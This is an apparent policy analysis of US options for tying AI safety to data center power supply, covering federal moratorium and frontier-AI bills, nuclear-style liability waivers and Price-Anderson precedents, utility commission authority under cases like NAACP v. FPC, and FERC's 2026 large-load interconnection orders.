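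As a safety measure it has a large gap, because companies could still train models in their existing data centers and use better algorithms to make those models more capable. The ban on upgrades would slow this, especially if it covers replacing old chips with new ones. The definition refers to equipment and server racks, which suggests that it might.

The bill would also require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, backed by subpoenas and inspections. The reports would cover finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals and wages. The list does not include which models a site trains or how anyone tests them, so readers would learn little about AI safety from the reports.

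A separate part of the bill addresses companies that might build abroad instead. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. The United States has no such laws yet, and few if any other countries combine all of these protections, so the ban would at first cover most of the world.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with nine cosponsors on June 24 (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Both went to committees, and by late August LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed no further action on the Senate bill. In March, Daly had judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*,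 2026). Unless Congress passes the bills before its term ends in early January, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A moratorium on data centers has since gained support from the right. After heavy Republican losses in the November midterm elections, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged colleagues to back one before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Sanders told Democrats there were "no more excuses". But many politicians who criticize data centers are mainly concerned about electricity bills, and a rule that makes developers pay their own costs would satisfy some of them. Matt Hasan, an economist, told Newsweek he preferred such a rule to a national halt, which he called "blunt and economically costly".

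Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia has proposed a statewide moratorium that would lift for individual projects that do not raise water or electricity bills, do not pollute, and involve no nondisclosure agreements or special deals. Unlike the federal bill, his proposal gives each company a way to get permission through its own actions. None of his conditions concerns the safety of the AI models.

### Regulating the developer directly

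Congress could avoid most of the problems with tenants and meters by regulating the companies that build frontier models, wherever they get their computing. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would do this. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

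The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to check developers' claims.

The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

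At the 300-megawatt site, any of these bills would apply to the AI developer, not the landlord. If the developer moved to another building, its duties would go with it. Evaluators would examine each new model, so nobody would rely on answers from an old connection form. The penalty would fall on the company that made the decision, without interrupting the cloud company's electricity supply.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is such an input, so a federal agency could slow a developer's growth directly, whereas a utility could do so only crudely, by withholding electricity.

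None of the three bills is law yet. Most measures in the strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. A state could add questions to its connection form sooner, if its laws allowed them. The form would at least produce a record of who was building what, even if nobody yet had the power to act on it.

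That record would still be useful after a federal law took effect. A regulator can evaluate only the developers it knows about, and Heim and colleagues warned that governments often depend on AI companies' own reports, which may be unreliable. Utilities could give the regulator a confidential list of their largest computing sites and their tenants. If the AI developer at the 300-megawatt site had never registered, the regulator could find its name on the list and ask why, and the utility would not have to refuse anyone power.

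## What could a liability waiver cover, and would courts enforce it?

A liability waiver is a promise to give up a legal claim, defense or immunity. A data center project could involve four such promises, each benefiting different people. US courts already enforce the most common one, in which a customer gives up claims against its utility over power failures. An AI developer could do more for public safety by giving up defenses against people its models harm, much as nuclear operators do for people hurt in a severe accident. But nuclear operators make that promise under a federal statute that lets victims enforce it and provides money to pay them, and both would be hard to achieve through a power contract alone.

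| Who makes the promise | What they give up | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| The data center, as a customer | Claims against the utility over power failures | The utility, and its other customers through lower rates |
| The data center operator or AI developer | The right to challenge the conditions on its power | The utility or government that set the conditions |
| Residents or a local government | Claims against the developer | The developer |
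| The AI developer | Defenses or immunities against people its models harm | The injured people |

No government appears to have made an AI developer give up defenses, immunities or the right to sue in return for power, so the useful precedents come from other industries. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes state measures meant to weed out speculative projects. The White House pledge of March 2026 concerns the supply and cost of electricity, according to McDermott's *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers*.

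### Claims over power failures

Power supply problems can cost a data center far more than the electricity itself. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, when a power shortage or another problem delays a new site, the developer owes damages under its contracts, its tenants may be liable to their own customers, and expensive chips lose value while idle.

Utilities use their tariffs to avoid paying for most such losses. PJM's transmission tariff excludes all damages except direct losses from gross negligence or intentional misconduct, as quoted in a comparison of these rules by Ontario's grid operator (IESO, 2021). Gross negligence is carelessness much more serious than an ordinary mistake. PECO, a Pennsylvania utility, limits its liability for an outage or a surge to $1,000, according to a case before the state's Public Utility Commission. PECO denied all 37 claims that customers filed over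 the event in that case.

Courts accept these limits partly because a utility cannot turn away a customer who might suffer a large loss, or charge that customer more for the risk. The Supreme Court of Texas gave this reason in *CenterPoint Energy Resources Corp. v. Fernando Ramirez and Minerva Ramirez* (2022), and added that limiting a utility's liability keeps rates lower for everyone. This reasoning is weaker for a 500-megawatt campus than for a household, because many utilities now write separate terms for very large customers and could charge them for the risk.

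The Texas case also shows that a tariff can bind people who never agreed to it. Fernando Ramirez was trying to repair a clothes dryer at his daughter's home when he accidentally opened the valve on an unused gas line, and the gas exploded and seriously injured him. A jury awarded him and his wife more than $6.9 million and put 34 percent of the blame on CenterPoint, the gas utility, which made its share about $2.3 million. The court ruled that CenterPoint owed nothing, because its tariff excluded liability for damage from gas escaping from a customer's own pipes and defined a consumer as anyone using the service. A regulator had approved the tariff, which gave it the force of law, so it applied to the Ramirezes even if they didn't know about it.

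That ruling concerned ordinary negligence. In an earlier Texas case, *Southwestern Electric Power Co. v. Grant*, the utility argued only that its tariff protected it from personal injury claims unless it had acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct. The court upheld the limit, noting that it was narrow and would not apply, for example, if an employee hit someone while driving to a job.

Massachusetts's Supreme Judicial Court went further in *Maryland Casualty Company & another vs. NSTAR Electric Company & another* (2015), holding that NSTAR's tariff barred business customers from recovering indirect losses, such as lost profits, even if the utility had been grossly negligent. A private company in Massachusetts cannot use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence, but the court treated a tariff differently because the public can challenge its terms before the regulator.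 The case followed a 2006 explosion during electrical work by two NSTAR employees, which started a fire in a Cambridge office building and closed it for about six weeks. Insurers paid three companies in the building for their losses and then sued NSTAR. They recovered only $17,062 plus interest, for property damage.

The AI developer in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips at a 300-megawatt site, could lose far more. If it rents out the chips for $2 an hour each, a three-day outage costs it $14.4 million in revenue. If a careless utility crew caused the outage and also destroyed $1 million of equipment, the developer could recover the $1 million under terms like NSTAR's, but not the lost revenue. Under PECO's cap, it would receive $1,000. Like the Ramirezes, the developer might face these limits even though its landlord signed for the power.

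A company that wants better protection can look for a private supplier. In *Contracting for Delivery Certainty in Data Center Power* (2026), the law firm Seyfarth advises data center developers that they will need more than electricity from such suppliers, including certainty about schedules and continuous service.

### Promises not to challenge the conditions

A state might also ask a developer to promise never to sue over the conditions attached to its electricity supply. This would give the state certainty but leave the developer without a remedy if the conditions turned out to be unlawful. Two US Supreme Court decisions help show how far a state could go in requiring such a promise.

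In the older case, *Terral v. Burke Construction Company* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped Arkansas from canceling a Missouri company's license to do business in the state. Arkansas law required officials to cancel the license of any company that sued an Arkansas citizen in federal court, or moved a case there without the other side's consent. Burke had done both. The Court held that a state cannot, as a condition of doing business there, make an out-of-state company give up its constitutional right to use the federal courts. The state also cannot punish the company later for using them, even if it had promised not to.

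The newer case is *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023). Robert Mallory, a former Norfolk Southern mechanic, sued the company in Pennsylvania, blaming his cancer on asbestos and other chemicals he had worked with on the job. He had worked in Ohio and Virginia, and the company was based in Virginia, but it had registered to do business in Pennsylvania in 1998. Under Pennsylvania law, a company that registers can be sued in the state's courts on any subject. Five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this law did not violate Norfolk Southern's right to due process, because the company had consented to be sued there by registering.

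A developer's promise never to challenge the conditions on its power supply would be closer to what Arkansas demanded of Burke than to what Norfolk Southern faced. Norfolk Southern had to defend itself in an additional court, but it could still argue there that it had not caused Mallory's cancer. Arkansas tried to keep Burke out of federal court altogether, and the developer's promise would go further if it covered state courts too. *Terral* protects access only to federal courts, so a developer's right to sue in state court would depend on other rules, including the general constitutional limits on what a state can demand in return for a benefit. State contract law might also help the developer. In the NSTAR case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court repeated an earlier warning that forcing people to sign releases to receive essential services, such as utilities, "might well offend public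 policy".

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Mallory*, thought the Pennsylvania law should fail because, like laws that kept companies out of federal court, it upset the balance of power between governments, which a company cannot sign away. She quoted an 1887 decision in which the Court accepted that a company might give up its right to federal court, but not "at all times and on all occasions". On that reasoning, a developer could drop its claim over a disputed bill as part of a settlement, but a state could not demand a promise covering every future dispute.

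A state could make better use of the majority's ruling by asking AI developers to accept lawsuits in its courts. A resident harmed by a model would then not have to argue first over whether the court had power over a company based elsewhere. Justice Samuel Alito, whose vote decided the case, doubted that Pennsylvania's law was compatible with the Constitution's limits on state interference in interstate trade, because he saw no legitimate local interest in a dispute between outsiders about events elsewhere. A state could answer most of that objection by limiting the promise to lawsuits by people injured within its borders.

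The developer might argue that it had no real choice. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed that Norfolk Southern had decided registration was worthwhile and could have run trains through Pennsylvania without it. A developer with a finished building and no other source of power has less freedom to refuse a waiver.

### Promises by neighbors

The public, rather than the company, might sometimes give up claims. A town could drop its appeal against a data center's permit in return for $2 million toward a new school. Residents could accept payments and agree not to sue over noise from the cooling equipment.

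Whoever signs a waiver must have the authority to give up the claims it covers. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, has drafted a template for agreements between communities and developers. It defines the community as the residents, workers and organizations in the area a project affects. That broad definition suits a developer's promise of benefits to everyone nearby, but it suits a waiver poorly because a neighborhood group can normally give up only its own claims, not those of residents who never signed. Likewise, a town normally can't waive homeowners' claims for damage to their homes.

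The Ramirezes lost a claim under terms they had never signed, but the claim was against the utility whose gas they were using. A tariff that protected a data center from its neighbors' claims would be much harder to justify as part of the price of electricity. It would also defeat the purpose of attaching conditions to power, since the government would be using its leverage to protect the developer from the public.

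### What nuclear operators give up

The closest precedent for making an AI developer give up legal defenses is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares several industries and calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because both might cause more damage than the usual forms of compensation could cover.

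The Act's rules are now in a section of the U.S. Code titled *Indemnification and limitation of liability*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can require an applicant to give up any immunity from public liability that federal or state law provides. It can also require the operator's insurance policies and agreements to waive certain defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a severe release of radiation. The operator then cannot argue:

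- that it was not at fault, or that the injured person's own conduct contributed to the harm;
- that it is immune because it is a charity or a government body;
- that the claim is too late, as long as the person sues within three years of when they knew, or reasonably could have known, about the injury and its cause.

Congress added this waiver of defenses in *Public Law 89-645* (1966). Under it, someone living near a nuclear plant who learns 15 years after a severe release that radiation gave her cancer could still sue, even if the state's normal deadline had passed. She would have to show that the release caused her illness, but not that anyone at the plant had made a mistake. The operator could still argue that she had failed to take reasonable steps to limit her losses. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents federal nuclear contractors, describes the result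 as a type of "no-fault" coverage.

In return, the operator's liability is limited to the insurance available to the industry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess, up to $158 million per reactor, which adds about $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. Above that amount, Congress decides whether and how to compensate victims, and it may impose a new charge on the industry to pay for it.

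The operators also get help with the timing and management of claims. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so full payment would take more than six years. Claims can go to a single federal court instead of many state courts, which also helps victims because the court can plan how to divide the money among them. Insurers and the NRC can also make emergency payments without asking victims to give up their claims.

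No accident has drawn on the shared layer. Claims from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the largest under the Act, came to about $71 million, well within one site's private insurance. The 2011 disaster at three reactors in Fukushima, Japan, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Act would limit liability for a similar accident in the United States to $47.8 billion.

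Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because nuclear companies do not have to insure against the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims can get money more reliably, and perhaps faster, than through an ordinary lawsuit. Both points are fair. The Act probably leaves victims of a moderate accident better off, but victims of an accident on the scale of Fukushima would depend on Congress for much of their compensation.

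### What an AI version would lack

An AI developer that gave up the same defenses in a power contract would get electricity in return, but no cap on its liability, no shared insurance and no single court for the claims. Few developers would accept unlimited liability without fault if they could get power elsewhere on ordinary terms. Those that did accept might be the ones with the least to lose. If a developer with $2 billion in assets caused $50 billion in damage, its victims could recover at most $2 billion from it, even if they won every case.

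*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes a fuller version of the nuclear system for AI. A developer would be liable, regardless of fault, for any "Critical AI Occurrence" involving its model, meaning an event that causes or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Nobody else would be liable, the law would cap total liability, and every frontier developer would have to carry insurance.

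Trout argues for mandatory insurance partly because a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one. The most successful developers may also be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay for it now. A cap would keep premiums affordable. Trout argues that raising it far above about $200 billion would probably lead developers to do less rather than make them more careful. That figure comes from a theoretical argument, not from evidence about how AI companies behave.

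The event that triggers the system would be difficult to define. Engineers can measure a release of radiation and usually trace it to one plant. Harm from AI varies much more, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that companies and insurers may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". Trout suggests defining the trigger by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat, or whether the event affected critical infrastructure.

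Proving the cause could be even harder. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital may not know which model they used. Even if it does, the developer could argue that the criminals would have succeeded without the model, or that the criminals, not the developer, caused the harm. The nuclear waivers stop an operator from denying fault, but victims must still prove what caused their injuries. An AI waiver that copied their wording would require the hospital to do the same.

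The AI industry also has fewer companies to share the cost. The nuclear industry divides its $15 billion layer among 95 reactors. If five AI developers had to provide the same amount, each would need to contribute $3 billion. Other countries add public money to private insurance. Under the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from national schemes and €300 million from a fund backed by several governments, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. A utility cannot commit public money in a customer's power contract.

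*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI losses seen so far, but insurers are adding more exclusions as those losses grow. Ordinary US property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but the Price-Anderson Act provides other coverage for them, and no comparable system exists for AI.

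Trout expects insurers to help prevent accidents as well as pay claims. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and advise operators on safety, as does an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer ignored the institute's warnings, it shared them with the company's board and the NRC, which led to both executives' removal. AI insurers would have a harder job, because a developer may train many new models in a year, while a reactor changes slowly. Trout accepts that insurance could support regulation but not fully replace it.

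### Could an injured stranger enforce the promise?

Suppose the AI developer at the 300-megawatt site has promised the utility not to deny fault if one of its models causes serious harm. Criminals then use one of the models to attack the hospital, which loses $40 million. The hospital never signed the power contract and may be in another state.

US contract law generally lets an outsider enforce a promise only if the parties intended to give that outsider an enforceable benefit. The hospital would have trouble showing this if the contract was mainly about electricity and mentioned injured people only in passing. The utility could try to enforce the promise itself, but it has little reason to sue for the hospital's benefit, because it lost nothing in the attack and receives $36 million a year for the developer's capacity.

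Even if the hospital could rely on the contract, it would probably have to accept the contract's limits. In an 1866 case that the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court discussed in its NSTAR decision, a telegraph company sent a message incorrectly, and the intended recipient sued. The recipient had no contract with the company, but the court held that he could not demand more care than the sender's contract required. The hospital might likewise have no claim if the developer's promise covered only models trained at the site and the criminals had used one trained elsewhere.

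Careful drafting would solve some of these problems. The contract could state that injured people may enforce the promise directly, and that the promise covers all of the developer's models and continues after the lease ends. Both the AI developer and its landlord would have to sign. Price-Anderson avoids doubt about enforcement because the U.S. Code expressly allows claimants to enforce the waivers in court.

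A state could also put the promise in a tariff, which has the force of law once a regulator approves it. The Ramirezes' case does not show that this would work for the hospital. They lost because they were using the utility's gas, which made them consumers under the tariff, but the hospital is not using the data center's electricity. A commission would also need authority to approve a term with so little connection to utility service.

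### Insurance, indemnity or a liability statute?

A utility could instead require the AI developer to show that it has liability insurance, perhaps for $500 million, the amount that each nuclear site carries. This would be easy to check, and it would make money available if the developer went bankrupt. But liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is legally responsible, so without a waiver or a change in the law, the hospital would still have to prove that the developer was careless. The utility would also have to read the policy closely to make sure it doesn't exclude AI.

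An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, would mainly protect the utility. In 1992, the Florida Public Service Commission approved tariff terms for the utility TECO that included an "Indemnity to Company" and a limit on the utility's liability for indirect losses. If the hospital sued the utility for supplying the power, a suitable indemnity would let the utility recover its costs from the AI developer. The hospital would benefit only if it won that case, which is unlikely because the utility did not build or control the model.

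A liability statute would help the hospital far more. Legislators could make developers responsible for defined harms regardless of fault, let victims sue them directly and require enough insurance to pay the claims. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would do part of this, but it covers only unintended actions, so it might not help the hospital if the model did exactly what the criminals told it.

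Legislators would have to decide whether to cap liability, as Congress did for nuclear power. A low cap would leave victims of a catastrophe without full compensation, while unlimited liability might make insurance impossible to buy. Legislators could cover victims' losses above the cap with public money or a charge on the whole industry. A utility cannot make those choices, but before supplying power it could check that a developer has the insurance the statute requires.

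## What does US utility law let a regulator demand?

A US utility regulator can demand money and information from a data center when it needs them to set fair rates or keep the grid reliable. It generally cannot use its control over electricity to pursue another public goal, such as safer AI, unless lawmakers have authorized it to. The same limit applies if a utility proposes such a condition, because the regulator usually has to approve the utility's terms of service.

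### Where a commission's powers come from

In its June 2026 order to PJM, FERC called itself "a creature of statute", meaning it can regulate only what Congress has authorized. State commissions likewise get their powers from their legislatures, though a few state constitutions also grant some directly. A judge reviewing a condition therefore starts with the wording of the utility law, not with whether the condition is a good idea.

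FERC cited a 2002 appeals court decision, *Atlantic City Electric Co. v. FERC*, which also bears on liability waivers. FERC had told utilities in PJM to give up their right under the Federal Power Act to propose changes to their own rates. The court held that FERC could not take away a right Congress had granted. By the same reasoning, a commission would struggle to make a data center give up a statutory right to appeal in return for power.

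Most utility laws require the regulator to keep rates and terms "just and reasonable" and to prevent undue discrimination. A range of rates can be "just and reasonable". They must be high enough for the utility to cover its costs and attract investors, but not so high that they exploit customers who cannot buy from anyone else. The standard also covers terms such as deposits, notice periods and curtailment.

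FERC can regulate practices as well as rates, but only practices that directly affect the rates under its authority. The Supreme Court approved that limit in 2016. Without it, FERC could claim power over anything that makes electricity more expensive, including the price of steel and the wages of construction workers.

### Which differences between customers count

Utilities routinely treat customers differently, which is legal as long as they have a good reason. The most common reason is cost. A factory that connects directly to a high-voltage line does not use the wires that run through neighborhoods, so its rate can exclude the cost of those wires. Utilities also have to build enough capacity for the busiest hours, so a customer that uses power steadily through the night can cost less per kilowatt-hour to serve than one that needs it mainly on hot afternoons. Risk can also justify different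 terms. AEP Ohio, for example, sets minimum bills for data centers because they might never use the capacity they reserve.

A regulator can consider what a customer uses electricity for when that use affects cost, timing or risk, or changes how much harm an outage would do. Utilities try to spare hospitals from rotating blackouts, for example, because patients could die. But the regulator needs evidence that the use makes a difference. In 2024, FERC found that evidence lacking and rejected a special rate for cryptocurrency mines. Wiseman and McHale warn that the rejection could push the mines' costs onto other customers, or lead utilities to look for other ways to keep mines out.

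Suppose two 500-megawatt campuses on the same road draw the same power at the same hours, and their owners have equally good credit. Both cost the utility the same to serve and expose it to the same risk. One developer has published its AI safety tests and the other has not. A commission that charged the second developer more, or connected it later, could not justify the difference on any of the usual grounds.

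### The duty to serve on a crowded grid

The duty to serve works best when a utility can expand fast enough to meet new demand. Wiseman and McHale explain that utilities once looked for customers whose demand peaked at different times. Factories used power during the day, when trolleys and household lights needed less of it, so the same power plants could serve them all. AI data centers typically run day and night, and a single one may take most or all of a new plant's output.

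Wiseman and McHale cite an assessment of ten utilities in the western grid, where new customers waiting for service had requested 44,650 megawatts, nearly as much as those utilities' entire peak demand. They also cite PJM's market monitor, which found that existing and expected data centers raised the total bill by about $7.3 billion, or 82 percent, in one auction that pays power plants to be available when needed. Utilities pass that cost on to their customers, so meeting the duty to serve one customer can make service more expensive for the rest.

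A utility's duty to serve everyone does not determine whom it should serve first. It could go in order of application, put projects that are ready to build ahead of the rest, or favor a campus that agrees to use less power at busy times. Courts would probably accept any of these methods, because each manages limited capacity. Wiseman and McHale want new standards that keep service reliable, charge large customers the costs they cause, and most benefit the whole system. A shortage gives a regulator more reason to rank customers, but it does not justify putting a careful AI developer ahead of a careless one if both need 500 megawatts.

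### *NAACP v. FPC*

In a case about job discrimination, the Supreme Court considered how far a power regulator may pursue goals other than regulating power. In 1972 the NAACP and other organizations asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to stop the electricity and gas companies it regulated from discriminating against workers. Their proposed rule would have required each company to adopt an affirmative action program, and it would have let workers bring complaints to the Commission.

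The Commission refused, saying that its job was the economic regulation of energy companies and that it saw no "necessary nexus" between that job and their employment practices. An appeals court agreed that the Commission could not police hiring in detail, but held that it could consider proven discrimination when issuing licenses and reviewing rates. Both sides appealed.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *NAACP v. FPC* (1976) without dissent. The NAACP's broader argument relied on the words "public interest", which appear throughout the federal power and gas laws. The NAACP argued that ending discrimination is in the public interest, so the Commission should work toward it. Justice Potter Stewart agreed that this was an important national goal and that Congress could have assigned it to the Commission. But he wrote that the phrase "is not a broad license to promote the general public welfare".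 Its meaning depends on the purpose of the law it appears in, and these laws were mainly meant to secure plentiful energy at reasonable prices.

The Court accepted a narrower argument, that the Commission must keep illegal and unnecessary costs out of customers' rates and that discrimination can create such costs. A company that has to give back pay to workers it wrongly turned away pays twice for the same work, and the Court said the Commission should stop it from charging customers for the second payment. The same applies to costs such as legal fees, as long as a court or the responsible agency can quantify them.

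The appeals court had listed other possible costs, including boycotts and the lower productivity of demoralized workers, but the Supreme Court did not endorse the whole list. Justice Lewis Powell added that nobody could calculate these costs without speculating, and that trying to would delay rate cases. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who agreed only with the result, objected to having two agencies handle the same problem. Congress had already made the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission responsible for employment discrimination, and a second regulator might issue conflicting orders.

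In the NAACP decision, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that the Federal Power Commission could consider conservation, the environment and competition as well as prices. Three years earlier, in *Gulf States Utilities v. FPC*, the Court had required the Commission to consider the effects on competition before approving a utility's sale of securities. In the NAACP decision, the Court also explained why the Federal Communications Commission could regulate hiring by broadcasters. That agency had to ensure that programs reflected the tastes and viewpoints of minority groups, and who worked at a station could affect what it broadcast.

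*NAACP v. FPC* interprets federal statutes, so it does not bind state courts interpreting state utility laws. Some state laws give commissions wider duties, for example on public health or the environment. Still, a company challenging an AI safety condition would probably cite the case and ask, as the Court did, what lawmakers created the commission to do.

### Four conditions for one campus

Suppose a state commission with ordinary powers over rates and reliability wants to impose four conditions on the imagined 500-megawatt campus. The developer would have to pay for a substation, describe its backup generators, disclose who owns the site and publish its AI safety tests.

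Paying for the substation is the easiest condition to defend. If the utility builds a $40 million substation that only the campus uses, the commission can make the developer pay for it, because otherwise other customers would pay for equipment they don't use. But the commission could not charge $60 million and spend the extra $20 million on AI safety research. If the substation also served a nearby town, the commission would need a reasonable way to divide the cost.

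The commission could also demand details of the backup generators. When a data center switches to its own generators during a disturbance, the grid can lose hundreds of megawatts of demand at once. Engineers need to know what triggers the switch, how much of the site the generators can supply and how long the fuel will last. The effect of the generators' diesel fumes on neighbors is normally a matter for an environmental agency. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, recognizes a similar limit in *Protect Ratepayers from Subsidizing the Costs of Data Centers*, which calls for FERC to require more disclosure about energy but notes that FERC has no authority over water use.

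Knowing who owns a data center helps a utility judge who will pay if the project fails, and can reveal a conflict of interest. An owner that also sells electricity to the utility might arrange a deal that favors its own data center. AI Now wants FERC to make power sellers disclose any affiliation with data centers. *NAACP v. FPC* supports asking about ownership, because the Court said the Commission could make whatever inquiries it needed to find improper costs. The case offers less support for publishing the answers, since a regulator can check an owner's finances in confidence.

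A requirement to publish AI safety tests is by far the hardest condition to defend. The Federal Power Commission regulated the companies whose hiring practices were in dispute, but a state utility commission regulates the utility, not the AI developer that buys its power. The best argument for the condition is a legitimate concern about rates: an AI accident could bankrupt the developer and leave other customers with its unpaid bills. But nobody can calculate how much a published safety test lowers the chance of bankruptcy, so Powell's objection to speculative costs applies, and the commission can protect customers more directly by asking for collateral. In a state with an AI regulator, Burger's worry about overlapping agencies would apply too.

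A commission could require one narrow kind of AI test. If software decides when the campus cuts its power use, the commission could ask for proof that the software obeys curtailment orders and does not make demand swing suddenly. Such a test would protect the grid, but it would not show whether a model trained at the campus could help someone build a weapon.

### What the Energy Department asked for

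Even a condition that is clearly about the grid may fall under a different regulator's authority. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright tried to move part of the connection process from the states to FERC. He used a law that lets the secretary propose a rule to FERC but leaves the decision to its commissioners. JD Supra's *DOE Directs FERC to Address Large Load Interconnection Procedures* reports that he wanted a final decision by April 30, 2026.

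The proposal covered customers above 20 megawatts. According to the National Law Review, it would have used FERC's existing seven-factor test to separate transmission lines from the local distribution lines that states regulate. Utility Dive reports that it applied only to direct connections to transmission lines, to avoid "even arguably affecting" states' rights. Customers would have paid standard deposits, and penalties if they withdrew. Those that agreed to curtailment would have received faster studies.

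Limiting the rule to transmission lines did not fully answer the states' concern, because a data center on a high-voltage line is usually still a retail customer, and states have historically regulated retail customers' connections. FERC had never claimed authority over those connections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

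### What FERC claimed instead

FERC's commissioners voted unanimously in June 2026 for a narrower approach. They claimed authority over the study that comes before the connection, and left open how far federal authority over the rest of the process might extend. They reasoned that a utility needs more transmission service before it can supply a 500-megawatt campus, and that a study of its request shows which lines and equipment the grid will need. The cost of these upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates, so the study directly affects those rates.

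For the imagined campus, FERC's reasoning divides the decisions as follows:

| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| How engineers study whether the transmission system can carry another 500 MW | FERC, through the grid operator's tariff |
| What the utility pays for transmission | FERC |
| How the utility divides that cost among its retail customers | The state |
| Which companies may sell power to the campus | The state |
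| The price and terms of the campus's retail service | The state |
| Where the developer may build | State and local authorities |

FERC suggested that PJM finish each study within 60 to 90 days. Engineers would have to consider quicker alternatives to new lines, such as equipment that lets existing lines carry more power. The utility would then sign an agreement to pay a minimum share of transmission costs, based on the megawatts it requested, even if the campus never opened.

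That agreement would address the objection AEP Ohio's neighbors raised. Kansas regulators likewise told FERC that their state's minimum bills cannot keep customers from having to pay for regional lines planned around data centers that never appear.

FERC also wants PJM to publish a searchable list of the grid upgrades that large customers require, with their estimated costs. State commissions could then see which costs data centers cause and charge the data centers accordingly. This disclosure condition fits FERC's task because it shows what customers are paying for.

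Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order does not address how PJM allocates the cost of network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC said it did not intend to change PJM's existing methods for dividing regional costs. Maryland households could therefore still pay for lines that Virginia's data centers helped make necessary, though they might get a clearer explanation of why.

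### Which connections the orders reach

The proposed 50-megawatt threshold is higher than the Energy Department's 20 megawatts. In PJM, the order also leaves out data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant, because FERC dealt with those separately in December 2025. According to Mondaq, FERC affirmed in that decision that states keep "exclusive authority" over retail rates, the terms of retail sales and where power plants are built.

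A campus in Georgia, which has no regional grid operator, would fall outside the June orders. That could change, because FERC kept the Energy Department's proposal open and did not rule out nationwide rules later, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. In the orders, FERC also told PJM to allow time for companies to finish agreements that were already close to completion.

On October 9, FERC rejected PJM's plan to curtail large customers without matching new generation. The decision left the issue largely to state governments, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). But *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026) reports that PJM can still change how it tracks very large new users. A state that wants data centers to bring their own power plants may therefore have to require it through its retail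 rules.

### Could the courts redraw the boundary?

No court is known to have ruled on the June orders. They contain preliminary findings and ask the grid operators to respond, so there is little for a judge to review yet. In Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, Matthew Christiansen, an energy lawyer at Wilson Sonsini, said nothing FERC proposed would impede the states' authority. He expected the grid operators' solutions to raise legal questions instead.

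The grid operators filed those solutions on November 16. Besides PJM's plan for joint studies, Howland reports, they include rules on flexible demand, cost transparency and customers that bring their own generating capacity. The capacity rules could revive the dispute over state authority, depending on whether they offer customers a choice or impose a requirement.

FERC can write its own rules if it finds the proposals inadequate. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that Commissioner David LaCerte said it would, calling this "a statement of duty" and not a threat. But FERC must first show that the existing terms are unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026) explains that PJM's market monitor failed to meet that burden in its complaint about large loads. A company or state that objected to FERC's final terms could ask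 FERC to reconsider and then go to a federal appeals court.

### Why most of Texas is different

Most of Texas gets its power from ERCOT's separate grid, so that power generally does not enter the interstate commerce that the Federal Power Act covers. But the Southwest Power Pool runs the grid in much of the Panhandle, another federally regulated operator covers part of the southeast, and El Paso is on the western grid. FERC's June orders could therefore apply to a data center campus near Amarillo but would not apply to an identical one in Dallas.

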